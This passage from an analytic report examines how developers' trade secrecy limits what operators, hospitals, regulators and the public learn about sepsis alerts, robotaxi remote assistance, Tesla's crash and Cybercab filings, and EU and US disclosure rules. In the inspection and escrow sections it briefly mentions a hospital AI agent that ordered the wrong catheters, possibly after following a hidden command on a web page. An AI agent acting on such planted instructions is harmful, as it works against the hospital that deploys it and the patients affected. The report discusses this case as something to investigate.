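In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays, using an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended.

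| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight of its alerts was correct. The correct alerts were often for patients doctors were already treating. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all the sepsis cases.

Epic had reported much better results. A common measure of such models is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic's figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

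Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. A different threshold would have changed the numbers in the table, giving fewer missed cases but more false alarms, or the reverse. It couldn't have changed the 0.63, which doesn't depend on any threshold, though retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have.

Epic also said that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that it gave customers information about accuracy. This weakens the description of the model as a black box. The hospitals in effect had the code, but they lacked independent evidence of how well it worked on patients like theirs. The Michigan team got that evidence from stored scores and patient records, and any hospital with the model could have examined its own. Few had published such results, so a hospital choosing a sepsis alert had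 to rely mostly on Epic's claims. US health rules on algorithm information later addressed part of this gap.

In 2022 Epic revised the model to use a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and to rely less on doctors' orders as inputs. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later found that the original model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent performance seems to have come from signs, such as their orders, that doctors were already worried. These figures are a poor guide to the revised model, which hospitals need to test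 separately.

A weak predictor can still be useful if staff respond to it well. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent the original model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. A hospital therefore needs to know how the alert performs with its own staff as well as its own patients, and a developer can't supply that information, however open it is.

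### Remote advice and remote driving

Robotaxis usually carry no driver, but people still help them remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Markey (2026) wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask about these remote operators. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that at a hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the company's operators work in the Philippines.

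Most of the companies limit these operators to advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's staff to the dispatchers who help human truck drivers. The staff can explain an unusual road closure, but the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Motional's reply describes a car that stops when it meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point and sends the operator a proposed plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage, and the car checks its surroundings again before moving. Unlike a doctor using a diagnostic program, these operators give the advice and the machine can overrule it.

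Tesla also allows remote driving, a form of traded control. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort in rare cases. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool. A specially trained operator can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

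The companies all claimed that their cars would reject dangerous advice. As a counterexample, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests the safeguard has a limit. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But when a person has to interpret a situation because the car can't, the car may have no independent way to detect a wrong answer.

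### Staff and delays

Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 remote operators on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or more than 40 vehicles per operator if the whole fleet is on the road. Half of its operators work in the Philippines and need a licence recognised there, but not an American one. The team that handles collisions and other emergencies works entirely in the United States.

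Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's operators don't watch particular cars and wait for something to go wrong, so they avoid some of the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. But they have to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds, which also worried Bainbridge.

Markey's office also collected figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the operator:

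| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to operator, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figures |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote advice. This weakens its criticism of Waymo's overseas centres. An extra tenth of a second matters little when the operator takes several seconds to answer and the car keeps driving itself. The most important omission is Tesla's failure to give a latency figure, because its operators may drive a car at 10 mph, and at that speed it travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

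### Seven ways of not answering

Markey asked each company how often remote sessions took place, for example per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of them the person's input changed the car's driving plan. None of the seven gave a number. His office describes this as a refusal by every company, but that leaves out how much their answers differed.

| Company | Reason given in its letter |
|---|---|
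| Waymo | The raw number isn't material to performance; the data are trade secrets |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, and companies measure it differently, so figures could mislead; confidential business information |
| Nuro | Details could harm security or privacy, or reveal proprietary information |
| Aurora | The frequency "varies"; operational details in general are proprietary |
| Tesla | Skips the question; a closing paragraph mentions trade secrets in general |
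| Motional | None |
| Zoox | None |

Press accounts of Tesla's answer conflict. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* says Tesla claimed that the information would reveal trade secrets, while Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say How Often Their “Self‑Driving” Cars Actually Need* says Tesla did not address the question at all. Both are partly right. Tesla's numbered answers skip from 1(b) to 1(d), omitting the question about frequency, but Tesla wrote at the end that "certain aspects of other inquiries" would reveal trade secrets, without identifying which.

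Waymo and May Mobility also claimed confidentiality when asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. This information may matter more than the rate. Motional said it had had none. Zoox said its public crash reports would mention any role its remote staff had played, though such reports wouldn't cover near misses.

### What the rate would give away

Waymo argues that publishing its figures would show competitors how its engineering is progressing and how it plans to expand. The argument has some merit, because a rival that knew the rate for each city and hour could work out where Waymo's cars have trouble and how many staff a new service needs.

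A single national average would reveal much less, and the companies have already disclosed some of what it would show. Waymo listed its ratio of operators to vehicles as secret but gave both numbers in the same letter. The number of operators also puts a ceiling on the average number of sessions per trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 paid trips in that time, so each trip gets less than 1.8 minutes of operator time on average. If a session took 30 seconds, there could be no more than about 3.5 per trip. The true figure may be far lower, and the ceiling doesn't show whether a car needs help on every trip or on one trip in fifty.

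Motional also volunteered that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. A rival can infer more about what Motional has learned to do from this drop than from an average rate.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by Futurism, thinks the companies keep quiet because the rate would show how far their cars are from real autonomy. The letters can't confirm that motive. But if disclosure would mainly embarrass the companies, that harm resembles the lost sales that the Supreme Court distinguished from the loss of a trade secret in the Monsanto case. American law may still treat an average rate as confidential, because since 2019 it has given great weight to whether a company keeps the information private. That is a good reason to doubt that the legal test identifies the secrets most worth protecting.

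### Whether the rate would measure safety

Markey asked Waymo how many requests its cars send to operators and how often a person's input changed the driving plan. Waymo withheld both figures. It argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of performance, because its cars resolve the vast majority before an operator answers. That objection is fair for the first figure but doesn't apply to the second, which would exclude those requests.

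May Mobility's objection about inconsistent measurements is stronger, and Markey unintentionally gives an example. A former Waymo operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported only 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles during 2020. Markey calls the discrepancy unexplained, but the two figures may count different events. If so, companies would need a common definition before their figures could be compared.

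Even a well-defined rate of requests for help would measure how much cars depend on people rather than how safe they are. A car that requests help often may never hit anything, and a low rate may mean that a car fails to request help when it should, such as before driving past a school bus. If regulators treated a low rate as a mark of safety, developers could improve their scores by making cars request help less readily.

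The rate is still needed to work out other risks. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 requests that people answer, the answers are wrong 1% of the time, and the cars reject 95% of the wrong ones. That leaves five unsafe manoeuvres. Someone who knew about those five but not the number of requests couldn't tell whether remote advice is nearly always sound or often dangerous. The rate also indicates what would happen if the connection failed. Most of the companies say their cars would stop safely, but a stopped car can be a hazard to others. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) describes Waymo incidents that delayed emergency crews and worsened traffic jams.

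### Tesla's crash reports

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and describe each one in writing. For most of a year, Tesla was the only company to have every description redacted as confidential business information, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Waymo, Zoox and May Mobility let the public read theirs, but Tesla argued that publication would cause it financial harm.

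People outside Tesla and NHTSA had to judge Tesla by the number of crashes because they could not tell what had happened in them. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, February 2026) reported an estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate, based on 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles.

In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 descriptions it had filed by then:

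| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped | 6 |
| Another vehicle drove into it while it was moving | 2 |
| A dog ran into the road | 1 |
| The automated system hit an object or a parked vehicle | 6 |
| A remote operator hit a fence or a barricade | 2 |

Electrek concluded that the automated system wasn't at fault in most of the crashes, and that the secrecy had probably made Tesla look worse than it deserved. But the descriptions don't make the earlier estimate wrong. Human drivers also get hit by other people, so anyone who removed those crashes from Tesla's record would have to remove them from the human record too.

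The descriptions also revealed how both remote-operator crashes happened, which the totals had not shown. Each time, the car was stuck, a safety monitor on board asked for help, and the remote operator who took over drove the car into something, at 8 mph in one crash and 9 mph in the other. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, neither car had passengers. A third such crash followed in Houston in May, when an operator helping a car out of a dead-end street drove it into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

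Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) remarks that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because crash reports contain only crashes. Three collisions would be alarming in 30 remote drives but not in 30,000. Only Tesla knows how many remote drives there have been, and it left that number out of its letter to Markey.

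Published descriptions need checking too. In another of the new reports, Tesla wrote that its car had stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but in a separate field of the same report it listed its car as "Backing". Readers could spot the contradiction only because both entries were public.

### A one-sentence answer about the Cybercab

Tesla has continued to claim confidentiality for whole documents elsewhere. In June 2025, as Shepardson reported for Reuters, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold from the public all its answers about the safety of its Texas robotaxis. That August, in a different Tesla investigation, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that no public version of Tesla's response was available because Tesla had requested confidentiality for all of it. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought confidentiality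 for marked material about eight reported incidents.

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or rear-view mirrors. Tesla began charging for rides in it in Austin on 3 September 2026. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, one of which requires a foot control for the brakes. A week after the launch, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the car, to be answered under oath. The agency wanted to know whether Tesla had temporarily installed controls for a human driver as part of the process, according to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026).

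Tesla responded to NHTSA on the Cybercab's safety by the extended deadline of 30 October. The public version contained one sentence, according to Rivers (2026) in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* (UA.News) reports that the only substantial document left public was a 30-page guide for emergency crews. NHTSA's chief counsel can still reject the confidentiality claim or require a public version. As of early November, the agency had not found that the car broke any standard.

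NHTSA has the answers it needs to do its job, but the public can't see how well it is doing it. Some of the file, such as detailed test data, may deserve protection. Tesla's explanation of how a car without a brake pedal meets a rule about brake pedals is harder to justify keeping secret. The explanation could be valuable to rivals such as Zoox, which obtained an exemption for its own car without a steering wheel but may build only 2,500 a year under it. But that value would come from an interpretation of a public safety rule, and other companies and road users have a strong claim to know what the rule allows.

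### Who lacked what

| | Operators | Deployers | Regulators and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Pilots didn't know MCAS existed | Nor did the airlines | FAA training officials didn't know about the low-speed version |
| Epic's sepsis alert | Clinicians had little evidence of how often alerts were wrong | Hospitals had the formula and Epic's figures, but few independent tests | Researchers had published little before 2021 |
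| Robotaxis | The letters don't show what remote operators lack | Often the developer itself | The public has no intervention rates; NHTSA has Tesla's Cybercab answers, but the public doesn't |

The critics' argument is strongest for the pilots, who had seconds to act and no other way to get the information they needed. That information would have fitted on a page and given competitors no advantage. The hospitals were better placed because they could test the alert on their own records, and the main failure was that so few did so and published the results. Robotaxi developers usually employ the remote operators and run the service, so they can give their own staff whatever they need without publishing it. Secrecy there mainly affects people who share the road with the cars and never agreed to rely on them.

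The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote operators. It also announced plans for a law that would set standards for the operators' location, qualifications and latency, and impose reporting requirements on the companies. The reporting requirements would do most to supply the information missing from the seven letters, provided they define an intervention and make companies count the ones that went wrong.

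## Rules for disclosure without publication

A developer can tell pilots what a system does and show its code to a regulator in confidence, without publishing either. Lawmakers could therefore settle much of the dispute about secrecy by deciding separately what each audience needs. Several have tried this, and their rules work fairly well for getting written information to the deployer, but most are vaguer about what the operator should see while the system is running.

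### The EU's instructions for use

The EU's 2024 AI Act places detailed duties on developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients or helps run a power supply. *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires these developers to supply instructions for use. The instructions must give the system's purpose, the accuracy the developer measured in testing, any known circumstances that could change that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe the arrangements for human oversight and any maintenance the system needs, including software updates.

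The European Commission's *Article 14* covers oversight itself. The system must reach the deployer in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to override it or bring it to a safe stop. The two articles answer some of the ship's officer's questions much better than others:

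| What an operator needs to know | What Articles 13 and 14 require |
|---|---|
| What is the system doing? | Overseers can monitor it and detect anomalies |
| Why? | "Where applicable", a description of what the system can offer to explain its output |
| What will happen next? | Nothing specific |
| How sure is it? | Tested accuracy and the known conditions that affect it, but not a confidence level for each output |
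| Can I change what it does? | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, intervene, or stop the system |

The power to intervene might cover smaller changes, such as dropping an arrival time from a ship's plan. But a developer could read Article 14 as requiring little more than a stop button and a way to reject the output, especially since its requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

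Neither article makes an exception for trade secrets, so a developer would struggle to justify leaving a known limit out of the instructions on the grounds that a rival might read them. But neither article requires the developer to give deployers its source code.

The instructions go to the deployer, who may not pass them on. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the requirement that deployers follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital still has to turn a long document into something a nurse can remember on a night shift.

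None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment or access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products under certain EU safety laws, including many medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant deadline can stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly.

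These articles mostly don't cover aircraft, cars and ships' equipment. The Act leaves them to their own safety laws, and only requires future rules under those laws to take its requirements into account. So the law with the clearest duty to inform operators doesn't directly cover most of the systems used by pilots, drivers and ships' crews, who have the least time to find things out.

### What a regulator may see in confidence

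Regulators get much more information than deployers. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives national authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. The authorities can get the source code only if they give reasons, need it to judge whether the system complies, and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

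Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential and to ask only for data they strictly need. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, these rules are meant to protect trade secrets, other confidential business information and the effective working of the Act.

Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025) that the Act protects companies too well. He worries that a company can claim secrecy with little evidence, while the regulator has to prove that it needs the material. Companies could hand over redacted documents and let the dispute drag on. He also objects that the Act doesn't distinguish between publishing information and showing it to an authority in confidence.

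The second complaint is hard to accept, because Article 74 covers showing information to authorities in confidence. The first is stronger, because the right to full access is less useful if a company can delay it for a year, and these articles contain no quick procedure for settling disputes over what is necessary. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy, after which the regulator would get access in a secure setting. A company with a real secret could easily meet that deadline, and would lose little by missing it, since the regulator still couldn't publish the material.

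### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's highest court has ruled on who should judge a claim of secrecy. The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too poor a risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it answered that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It refused to say more, claiming a trade secret.

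An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this wasn't enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. CK went to court again. The judges noticed that the agency had given CK information showing her credit to be very good, but had told the phone company that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. They appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same calculation had produced over about a year, so that she could check it.

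EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them, mainly so they can contest it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK, the woman in the case, how far different data would have changed the result.

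Suppose a score of 60 wins the contract and CK scores 54. The agency can tell her that her address lowered her score by 8 points without revealing its formula, and she then knows what to dispute. This explanation resembles the test in which the officer removes the 06:00 arrival time and sees whether the ship's plan changes.

The ruling also took the decision about secrecy away from the company. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country can't fix the outcome in advance. A company that thinks the explanation contains a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person receives. This matters because, as CK's case shows, only someone who can see the real calculation can tell whether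 a short explanation of it is accurate.

Gauci reads the ruling as creating a presumption in favour of transparency, which goes further than the judgment does. The judges required a balance in each case, and an authority could still decide that CK should see very little.

The ruling covers people assessed by an algorithm, such as CK, who has rights over data about herself. It gives a doctor who uses an algorithm no right to an explanation of a patient's score. The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help the patient either if the doctor really makes the decision. The process is also too slow for operators, who may have only seconds, since the ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court first found in CK's favour. Its two main ideas would still suit a rule for operators. Disclosing a formula is not enough to explain a result,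 and a company shouldn't decide whether its own claim to secrecy is valid.

### Data from equipment the deployer owns

Deployers in the EU can also get information through the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. A user is whoever owns, rents or leases the product, so a shipping company has the right to data from its ship's navigation equipment and a hospital to data from its ventilators. The data must be free of charge, as good as the manufacturer's own and, where relevant and technically feasible, continuous and in real time.

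The manufacturer can protect trade secrets in the data, but it has to go through several steps:

- It identifies the secret data and agrees with the user on measures to keep them confidential.
- If the user won't agree, or breaks the agreement, it can withhold or suspend those data.
- If the measures wouldn't be enough, it can refuse specific data, but only in exceptional circumstances and only by showing that serious economic damage is highly likely.

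The manufacturer must give written reasons for withholding data or refusing to share it, and must notify the national authority. The user can challenge the decision. A single sentence declaring a whole file confidential, like the one Tesla used in the public version of its Cybercab answers, wouldn't meet this standard. The right to the data covers only the user and others the user chooses, not the public, and the user may not use the data to develop a competing product.

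An operator's right under the Data Act covers raw readings and data prepared for use, but not conclusions that the manufacturer's own complex software draws from them. The shipping company could therefore get the rudder angle every second and use it to warn its officers of a slowly growing steering fault that the autopilot is masking. It probably couldn't get the penalties the route planner used to rank a turn above slowing down, so it would learn little about why the planner chose the turn.

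### The American list of facts, and its repeal

The United States briefly had a rule for hospital tools like Epic's sepsis alert. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies patient-record software, issued the rule, known as HTI-1. It covered software that learns relationships from training data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers didn't have to include such tools in certified software, but those who did had to supply a list of facts called source attributes.

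The HTI-1 rule listed 31 items for developers of predictive tools to disclose. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) mentions the tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. Others covered tests on outside data, so a hospital could have learned whether anyone had independently checked a sepsis model. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply.

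HTI-1 required the facts about the software, called source attributes, to be in plain language, but allowed them to be placed behind a link. The regulation quoted in *Decision support interventions* (2024) required the software's advice to appear while the clinician was using it. A clinician could therefore see an alert without seeing anything about its reliability. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and developers to "show me the source attributes!"

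Few seem to have done so. In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the list. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports.

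ONC published the final HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that ONC dropped most of its original plan, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34. It still removed the source attributes and a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, partly because developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users.

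That is believable, and it fits the evidence that busy people don't read explanations from a machine that is usually right. It is a much weaker argument against giving the facts to hospitals. A committee choosing a sepsis alert needs to read them once, before the hospital uses the alert on thousands of patients. The number of clinicians who open a link doesn't measure how useful the facts are to that committee. ONC could have kept the list for buyers and let hospitals decide what clinicians should see.

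Hospitals can still use their contracts to request the same facts, and The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting these facts, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people who would know what to ask for.

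### Explanations for crews and controllers

The most detailed requirements for operators come from aviation. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. EASA distinguishes the explanations engineers and investigators need from "operational explainability", the explanations given to the crew or controller while they work.

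A company that wants approval for such a system should work out, for each output, what explanation the person needs. It should match the detail to the task, the situation and the person's expertise, and time the explanation according to how urgent the situation is. The person should be able to ask for more explanation. The system should indicate how reliable its output is and warn the person when it is operating under unsafe conditions. The company should make sure each explanation is valid.

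This approach addresses several problems that the AI Act leaves open. As Miller proposed, an explanation can come before or after a flight if there is no time to read it during the flight. Without the requirement for valid explanations, a ship's planner could turn towards a fishing boat it had failed to detect and display safety as the reason. There is less evidence for the reliability indicator, since confidence scores have often failed to help people.

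The 2024 guidance wasn't binding. In November 2025, EASA turned its approach into its first formal proposal on AI, and it planned a second to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Until those specific rules are in force, a pilot can't use the framework to demand an explanation from the cockpit software.

### Stating limits where the operator will meet them

Documented limits and test results help operators the most while doing developers the least commercial harm. But a limit on page 80 of the instructions is of little use during the work. The deployer can cover the important limits in training and checklists, and the developer can make the system detect when some of them are reached. For example, if nobody has tested a ship's planner in waves above four metres, the display can show a warning about this when waves reach that height.

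Test results need converting as well, because the same alert can deserve very different amounts of trust in different places. At Michigan, the sepsis alert caught 33% of the hospital stays with sepsis and also went off in 17% of the others. About 7% of stays involved sepsis. Suppose those two rates held on wards with more or less of it:

| Stays with sepsis | Correct alerts per 1,000 stays | False alerts per 1,000 stays | Chance that an alert is right |
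|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 167 | About 1 in 26 |
| 20% | 66 | 136 | About 1 in 3 |

A nurse can use "about 1 in 26 on this ward" when deciding how to respond to an alert, and publishing it would reveal almost nothing about the model to a rival. Rates may differ between wards, so the hospital should replace the estimate with its own count once it has enough alerts.

The developer also has to keep the document up to date, because operators need to know whether earlier limits still apply after a software change.

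### Inspection and escrow

Inspection under confidentiality can find weaknesses that nobody has documented. It gives operators no information while they work, but they can benefit later from a redesign, a new limit or a better warning. This requires that the inspector be allowed to tell operators about dangers, so the confidentiality agreement should protect the code and the data but not safety findings, such as that the system fails in fog. An agreement that covers everything the inspector learns could prevent them from warning people exposed to a serious fault.

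The deployer's own experts can sometimes inspect the secret material. In EU lawsuits over trade secrets, a court can restrict secret documents to a small group, but the group must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. Under a similar arrangement, one of an airline's safety engineers could read the developer's full fault records and write the pilots' instructions from them. The hospital whose AI agent ordered the wrong catheters could ask an independent expert to read the agent's full reasoning. The expert would tell the hospital whether the likely cause was a misread catalogue or a hidden command, and the developer wouldn't have to release the text.

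Escrow means leaving the secret with a neutral third party, who releases it only if an agreed event occurs. Companies have long used it for source code, usually in case the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. For a learned model, the deposit has to include the weights and the software needed to run them. Retraining the model would also require the training data. Someone should check that the deposit works before it is needed.

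Escrow helps the operator when the developer is gone and a fault needs fixing, though it does nothing for the operator during normal operation. Without it, the operator may have to switch off a system that staff depend on. Escrow could also preserve old versions of a model. If the developer has withdrawn the model, the hospital might be unable to rerun its catheter order, but an escrow agent who held that version could rerun the order with and without the suspicious web page.

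### Proving which model is running

Cryptography can prove some facts about a secret model without revealing it. The simplest method is a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. If anyone alters the file, the fingerprint changes. A regulator records the fingerprint of the model it tested. Before a ship leaves port, its computer calculates the fingerprint of the installed model and compares it with the recorded one, which takes seconds or minutes. This has the modest benefit of showing the officer that the limits they learned in training apply to this version, without the developer disclosing any secrets.

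A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting a developer prove that a particular hidden model produced an output, or reached a certain accuracy on a test, without showing anyone the weights. These proofs take a lot of computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Smaller models need less time and the methods are improving, but a proof may still come too late for someone like the officer with a ship crossing ahead, who had only about eight minutes before a 30-degree turn would no longer be enough.

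A bigger problem than speed is that these proofs establish only that the software ran as designed, which an operator rarely doubts in an emergency. On the Lion Air flight, a proof would have confirmed that MCAS was working as Boeing had built it, even though it was responding to a false sensor reading. Proofs are more useful to an auditor who suspects a company of testing one model and selling another.

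### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid much of this by not using unreadable models for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also argues that simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones on carefully prepared ordinary records with meaningful entries, such as age or blood pressure.

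One of her examples is a score called 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure. Doctors add up points for a few features of a brain-wave recording, plus one point for a previous seizure. Two points mean a risk of about 27%, and three points about 50%. If a patient has three points but the doctor learns that the "previous seizure" was only a faint, the doctor removes a point and the estimated risk falls to about 27%. Of the methods described here, this one gives an operator the most help during the work, because the doctor can see the reason for the score, find the mistake and correct it without the developer.

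Simple models do less well with camera images, radar and language, which many newer systems depend on. Rudin answers that researchers can build image models that compare parts of a picture with known examples. Such a model is still much harder to check at a glance than a list of points. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. He thinks doctors should ask for careful evidence that a tool is accurate and worry less about whether they can understand how it works.

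In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had about 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. The participants weren't property experts, and a doctor who uses the same score every day might do better.

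Readable models also conflict with secrecy more directly than anything else in this section. A nurse who can work out a score by hand can tell anyone how to do it, so the developer can't realistically keep the model secret once its customers' hospitals have taught it to their nurses. The developer would have to make money from something else, such as maintenance or testing.

Rudin has a milder proposal that avoids this. A company that sells a complex model would have to report how accurate a simple one is at the same task, which reveals nothing about the product. Suppose the complex model is right 90% of the time and the simple one 89%. The override formula shows how staff can reverse that order. If they catch 30% of the simple model's errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct decisions, accuracy rises to about 90.5%. If they catch only 10% of the complex model's errors and wrongly override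 at the same rate, accuracy falls to about 89.2%. The simple model comes out ahead only if being able to read it helps staff catch more mistakes, and in the apartment experiment, being able to read the model made people catch fewer. A hospital would have to try both models with its own staff to find out which works better.
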